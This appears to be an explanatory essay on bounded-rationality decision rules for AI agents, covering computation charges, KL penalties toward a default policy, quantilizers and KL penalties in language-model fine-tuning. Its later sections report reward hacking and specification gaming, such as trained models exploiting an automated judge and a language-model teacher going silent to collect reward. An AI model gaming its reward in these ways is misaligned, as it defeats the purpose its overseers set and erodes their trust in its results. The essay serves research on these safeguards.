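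The method in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) trains even less of the model, adjusting only the token that determines whether a long chain of reasoning begins. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) describes work by Hammar and colleagues, who treat a model's repeated revisions of an answer as a problem of when to stop. The threshold they derive does not depend on how many rounds remain, so a machine could apply it without planning ahead.

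Models do much worse when several problems compete for the same computation. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on sets of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with a point value for each problem and one token budget for the whole set. The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given, and a problem's point value had almost no effect on how much they reasoned about it. In one version with ten problems, 32% of their reasoning went to problems they had failed even with a far larger budget.

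When Fan and colleagues told the models to plan, most of them spread their effort over more problems but did not favour the valuable ones. With 20 problems, every model scored lower when it divided the budget itself than when a designer gave it an equal share for each problem and it solved them separately. The average difference was 5 points, though part of this may come from having so many problems in one prompt.

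### The test decisions

Charging the agent for computation gives it a good reason to handle the linked contracts with a rule that needs few evaluations. Suppose each evaluation of a set of contracts lowers utility by 10^-12 units. Checking all 2^50 sets lowers it by about 1,100 units, and because utility is the logarithm of wealth, no realistic gain could make up for that. Camara's greedy rule needs 100 evaluations, which lower utility by 10^-10 units.

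The greedy rule misses the gain of about 0.09 units from accepting both of the first section's contracts on one coin. A program could catch such pairs by running the greedy rule and then checking every pair of contracts it rejected, which takes at most 1,225 more evaluations, for a charge of about 10^-9 units. The extra check is worthwhile if the designer expects such a pair in more than about one in 75 million menus. Charging for computation doesn't make the best combination easier to find, but the agent can use the charge to decide how much to search.

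In the repeated hazard, the best program refuses the shortcut without calculating anything, because the designer can work out the shortcut's value of −9 once for the whole fleet.

Charging for computation handles the long-shot offer badly. The agent needs only one multiplication and one subtraction to find the net gain of 99 units, so the charge is very small and the agent accepts. The charge would have to exceed 99 units for the agent to refuse, and at that rate thinking about whether to take an umbrella would not be worthwhile either.

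The charge matters more when nobody states the odds and the agent has to find them by simulation. By the earlier calculation, finding an event with probability p takes about 3/p simulations. If the charge is 10^-13 units per simulation, the agent is charged about 3,000 units to look for the long-shot prize, far more than the 99 it could gain. It is charged only 0.03 units to look for the loss in the hazard, and could save 9. At this rate, the agent has reason to investigate the hazard but not the long shot. But a mugger can avoid the charge by stating the odds, or far outweigh it by offering a prize of 10^34 units.

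## Staying close to a default policy

A penalty on running time does little to stop an agent from accepting the long-shot offer. A designer can instead penalise the agent for departing from its default policy, the distribution of actions it would follow before any optimisation. The default might be a habit, an equal chance of each option, or an imitation of what people do.

### A penalty for changing behaviour

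Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, propose that an agent choose the probability p(x) of each action x so as to maximise

Σ p(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/p₀(x)).

Here U(x) is the expected utility of action x, and p₀(x) is its probability under the default policy. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy from the default, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies match. If the agent always takes an action that the default policy takes once in a million times, the divergence is ln(10^6), or 13.8 nats. Each nat reduces the objective by 1/β units of utility.

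The best policy multiplies each default probability by e^(βU) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(x) = p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)).

To see why, solve this equation for U(x), which gives U(x) = (1/β) × [ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) + ln Z]. Substituting that into the objective for any policy r turns the objective into

(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × Σ r(x) × ln(r(x)/p(x)).

The first term is the same for every r. The sum in the second term is the divergence of r from p, which is never negative and is zero only when r equals p. So p does better than every other policy.

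In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is worth 1 unit more than leaving it. A walker whose default is to take it half the time will take it 52% of the time when β is 0.1, 73% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 5. At β = 0 the agent follows its default, and as β grows it comes closer to maximising expected utility.

### Drawing options until one is good enough

A machine can follow this policy without calculating Z or comparing all its options. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give a sampling procedure:

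1. The agent draws an action x at random from its default policy.
2. It accepts x with probability e^(β(U(x) − U*)), where U* is a target at least as high as the utility of the best action.
3. If it rejects x, it draws again.

The chance of drawing and then accepting x is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)), as the solution requires.

The first section's two contracts on one coin show how this works. Suppose the agent's default gives each of the four combinations an equal chance:

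| Contracts accepted | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 26% | 13% |
| First only | 25% | 21% | 1% |
| Second only | 25% | 23% | 5% |
| Both | 25% | 31% | 81% |
| Average number of draws | 1 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

A higher β makes the agent more selective, so it draws more options before it accepts one. In this sense, β measures how much searching the agent can do. The average number of draws never exceeds 1 divided by the default probability of the best option, a limit of 4 in this example. With 50 contracts and a default that makes every set equally likely, the limit is 2^50, so the best set is no easier to find than before.

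Ortega and Braun also prove that, as β grows, the policy approaches that of an agent that draws β options and keeps the best. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because for large β both agents almost always pick the best option. For moderate β, they can behave very differently.

Ortega and colleagues intend the procedure to avoid the regress of deciding how to decide, because their agent never weighs the resources its own reasoning uses. It searches until those resources run out, and only an outside observer describes it as trading utility against divergence. Someone still has to set β and the target beforehand.

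### A price that a large promise can outweigh

Suppose the agent has β = 0.1 and by default accepts one in a million offers like the long shot. Accepting is worth 99 units more than refusing, so its weight is 10^-6 × e^9.9, or about 0.02, compared with about 1 for refusing. The agent therefore accepts about 2% of the time. If the prize is 40% larger, the agent accepts about half the time. If the prize is ten times as large, accepting is worth 999 units more than refusing, and the agent refuses less than once in 10^37 offers.

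The penalty fails because it has a maximum. An agent that always accepts diverges from the default by 13.8 nats, so its penalty at this β is 138 units, and any promise worth much more than that outweighs it. If the agent accepted only once in 10^12 times by default, the maximum would only double, to 276 units. Only a default probability of exactly zero is safe, because multiplying zero by e^(βU) leaves zero. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) makes the same point about image generators, which under such a penalty can never produce an image that the original model could not.

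Lowering β would increase the penalty on each nat, but at β = 0.1 the walker takes the umbrella only 52% of the time. For the walker to take it 99% of the time, β must be about 4.6, at which point the agent almost certainly accepts the long shot. The rule is therefore hard to count as an amendment, because any β that protects the agent from long shots also spoils its ordinary decisions.

A designer could fix the target U* at, say, 50 units and never raise it, which would in effect cap the utility of actions. The agent would then accept any action worth more than 50 as soon as it drew it, so a larger promised utility would make no difference. It would accept the long shot about 0.015% of the time. Ortega and colleagues rule this out because the agent would no longer be maximising their objective.

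Limiting the number of draws also works. An agent that draws 100 options and keeps the best can accept the long shot only if accepting it is one of the 100, which happens about one time in 10,000, however large the prize is.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule with the same kind of limit. An agent that follows it, called a quantilizer, ranks its actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q of its default policy. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of what it would have done by default. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, describes a quantilizer with a default based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximiser.

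The rule protects against costs that the designer left out of the utility function. MIRI's example is a machine that trades shares to make money and takes no account of whether it causes a market crash. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee formally. A quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction q and divides the remaining default probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1. (An action on the boundary keeps only part of its probability.) No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

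Q(x) ≤ p₀(x)/q.

Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(x) × c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p₀(x) × c(x).

The quantilizer's expected damage is at most 1/q times the default policy's, and this bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the damage is. If human traders cause an average of 0.001 units of unmeasured damage per decision, a quantilizer that imitates them with q = 0.01 causes an average of at most 0.1.

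No rule that keeps every action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the default policy has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer. The quantilizer gives the best action as much probability as this limit allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

In the long-shot offer, a default acceptance rate of 10^-6 becomes at most 10^-6/0.01 = 10^-4, whatever anyone promises. For the repeated hazard, suppose that the default takes the shortcut half the time:

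| Policy | Accepts the long shot | Accepts with a prize ten times larger | Takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Divergence penalty, β = 0.1 | 2% | Almost 100% | 29% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% | Never |

With the penalty, the fleet still loses an average of 2.6 × 10^12 units a day. The quantilizer refuses the shortcut because refusing has the higher expected utility and the default policy assigns refusing a probability far above 1%. The quantilizer restricts unusual actions but, unlike an agent with a threshold on outcomes, counts the 10^-11 chance of disaster in full.

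A cap on divergence restricts an agent much less than quantilization does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never diverges from its default by more than ln(100), or 4.6 nats. But an agent that only had to keep its divergence below 4.6 nats could accept the long shot 38% of the time.

### What a quantilizer gives up

A quantilizer limits good actions as strictly as bad ones. If the default policy would produce a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it at most once in 10,000 attempts, even if it correctly predicts that the cure works.

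The loss also occurs in an ordinary problem, that of the linked contracts. In the menu where each of 50 clients has an old contract and a possible replacement, a default that chooses between them by tossing a coin for each client raises the expected logarithm of wealth by 0.46 on average. The top 1% of its choices raise it by 0.57, and the best plan raises it by 0.68. A machine can approximate the top 1% by drawing a few thousand combinations and ranking them, but Camara's greedy rule finds the best plan with far less work.

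The quantilizer also avoids long shots only because the default does. If the default accepted them 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always accept them.

Carey tested quantilizers in three video-game and robot simulations where the stated reward differed from the true goal. In one, a simulated robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the true goal was to hop forward for as long as possible. An agent trained to maximise the reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the maximising agents in all three simulations. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations at hopping, but in the other two simulations the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

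### Unsafe defaults and repeated choices

The guarantee limits risk only relative to the default. If the default causes a disaster once in 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause as many as one in every ten decisions. If the default causes one in every 100, the guarantee allows a disaster every time.

Repeated choices cause a different problem, because the limit of 100 applies to each choice separately. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps, and the default takes each step 1% of the time, so it completes the plan about once in 10^10 attempts. If each step looks like the best option when the agent reaches it, a quantilizer that chooses separately at each step is certain to take all five. Over five choices, the plan can become 100^5, or 10^10, times as likely.

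The designer can have the agent quantilize over whole plans, which brings the limit on the harmful plan's probability back to one in 10^8. But this makes the agent much less useful. Suppose it makes 1,000 separate choices, each between a good option worth 1 unit and a bad option worth nothing, and the default policy picks between them by coin toss. A quantilizer that chooses step by step gets all 1,000 right. One that draws from the top 1% of whole plans averages about 542 units, compared with 500 for the default.

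Choosing step by step is safe when the hidden cost is a sum of separate costs from each choice, since each of these stays within 1/q times the default's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions under the assumption that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy. This assumption appears to exclude plans whose harm depends on several steps together, which are the plans a designer would worry about most.

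### Divergence as the cost of thought

Ortega and colleagues justify the divergence penalty with three conditions on the penalty for narrowing a set of options to a smaller one. It must depend only on the chance that a random draw from the larger set lands in the smaller one, it must rise as that chance decreases, and it must have the same total whether the narrowing happens in two stages or all at once. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of the chance satisfies all three conditions, and the divergence follows from it.

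The condition about stages does not fit the work of searching. Suppose someone wants a flat with two features, each found in 1% of flats. If they draw flats at random until one has both, they need about 10,000 draws. If they can settle the features separately, they need about 100 draws for each, or 200 in all. The logarithm assigns both searches 9.2 nats of effort. It also assigns the same added effort to going from one draw to ten as to going from 100,000 to a million, although a computer that draws one at a time takes far longer over the second. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relationship between their measure and running time or memory "is not known".

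Ortega and Braun also give the logarithm a physical basis. At constant temperature, squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −ln p. This argument covers only the work of putting something into a chosen state, not the calculation needed to choose that state.

Divergence is a reasonable measure of how unusual an agent's behaviour is, but a poor measure of how much the agent thought. A chess player who thinks for an hour and then makes the move they would have made at once has a divergence of zero, while an agent that accepts the long shot after one multiplication can incur a divergence penalty of 138 units.

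Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, justify the penalty in a way that does not depend on how much computation thinking takes. They prove that an agent with this penalty behaves as if it were playing against an imaginary adversary. The adversary can lower the payoff of any action, but it incurs a penalty of its own that grows exponentially with the reduction. Its best strategy leaves the agent indifferent between its actions, so in the long-shot offer it lowers the payoff of accepting by 99 units more than the payoff of refusing. This justification may appeal to a designer who suspects that someone has tampered with the utilities. But a mugger can inflate a promise without any penalty, and the designer has no evident reason to assume that an adversary would face an exponential one.

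Both rules also require a reason for choosing one default over another. A default that gives every option an equal chance depends on how the designer lists the options. If the list contains three ways of accepting an offer and one way of refusing it, the agent accepts 75% of the time by default.

A default based on human behaviour has a better justification, because people have tried these actions many times and lived with the results. *When to use quantilization* adds that a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but ought not to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This justification is weaker when a machine's circumstances differ from people's. In the repeated hazard, human habits do not reflect the danger to the fleet, because a person who takes the shortcut will probably never suffer the loss.

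### The penalty in language models

Developers use the same penalty to train language models. They first train a model to predict text, then train it to write responses that score highly on a reward model, a program that estimates how people would rate them. With too much of this second kind of training, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, a problem known as over-optimisation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most popular safeguard as of 2026 is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to control theory and credits Ziegler and colleagues with adopting it for language models in 2019. In this literature, β is usually the weight on the penalty, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so it is the inverse of Ortega and Braun's β.

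*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the solution as an application of Bayes' theorem, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Under this view, an inflated reward acts like false evidence, and enough of it will outweigh the prior.

Experiments have produced mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model to score well with an automated judge, using four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and no penalty. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed that all five versions exploited the first judge's weaknesses to a similar degree. *ARMOR* (2026) found that penalties of the usual strength did not stop over-optimisation, while much stronger ones stalled training. But in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a model trained on an ordinary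 reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty became unnecessary when the reward model was deliberately pessimistic about unfamiliar responses. Consistent with this, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it.

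*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes a result by Kwa and colleagues for rewards with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extremely high scores falls slowly as the scores rise. With such rewards, even a tiny KL divergence from the default policy allows the average reward to grow without limit. Similarly, an agent with a budget of 0.01 nats could accept the long-shot offer 0.16% of the time, and a large enough prize would raise its average reward to any level. The paper suggests replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme rewards.

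Some developers periodically reset the default to the partly trained model. In theory, k rounds of this have the same result as one round with a penalty k times weaker. An agent with β = 0.1 that accepted the long shot 2% of the time after one round would accept it 99.7% of the time after two, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always accept it after three. Yet *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that models trained with these resets achieved a higher true reward than models trained in a single round. Its explanation is that the result depends on the path of training as well as the policy that training would eventually reach.

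Even a strict limit on divergence may not help if the default only imitates someone trustworthy. A careful person might never accept the long shot, and a default that copied them perfectly would keep the agent from ever accepting. But an imitator trained on limited data cannot rule acceptance out, and if it assigns acceptance a probability of 10^-6, the agent can raise that probability without exceeding the limit. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem persists however much data an ideal imitator has. After any simple event that has never happened before, the imitator must assign a non-negligible probability to people switching to some other simple behaviour. An agent can then switch to a simple high-reward policy with a small, one-time increase in divergence.

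Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with a language model playing a teacher, which earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the default policy for each conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a middling reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added almost none. A budget of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the default does once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers are silent in this way even that often. Another language model preferred the original teacher's conversations to those of the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

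Cohen and colleagues had first tried a fixed penalty per nat, as in Ortega and Braun's rule. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They propose a more pessimistic default, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person would give it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a human for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, anything the person would never do gets a probability of zero, which stays at zero however much reward the agent expects from it. Computing this default exactly is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues left open how to approximate it.
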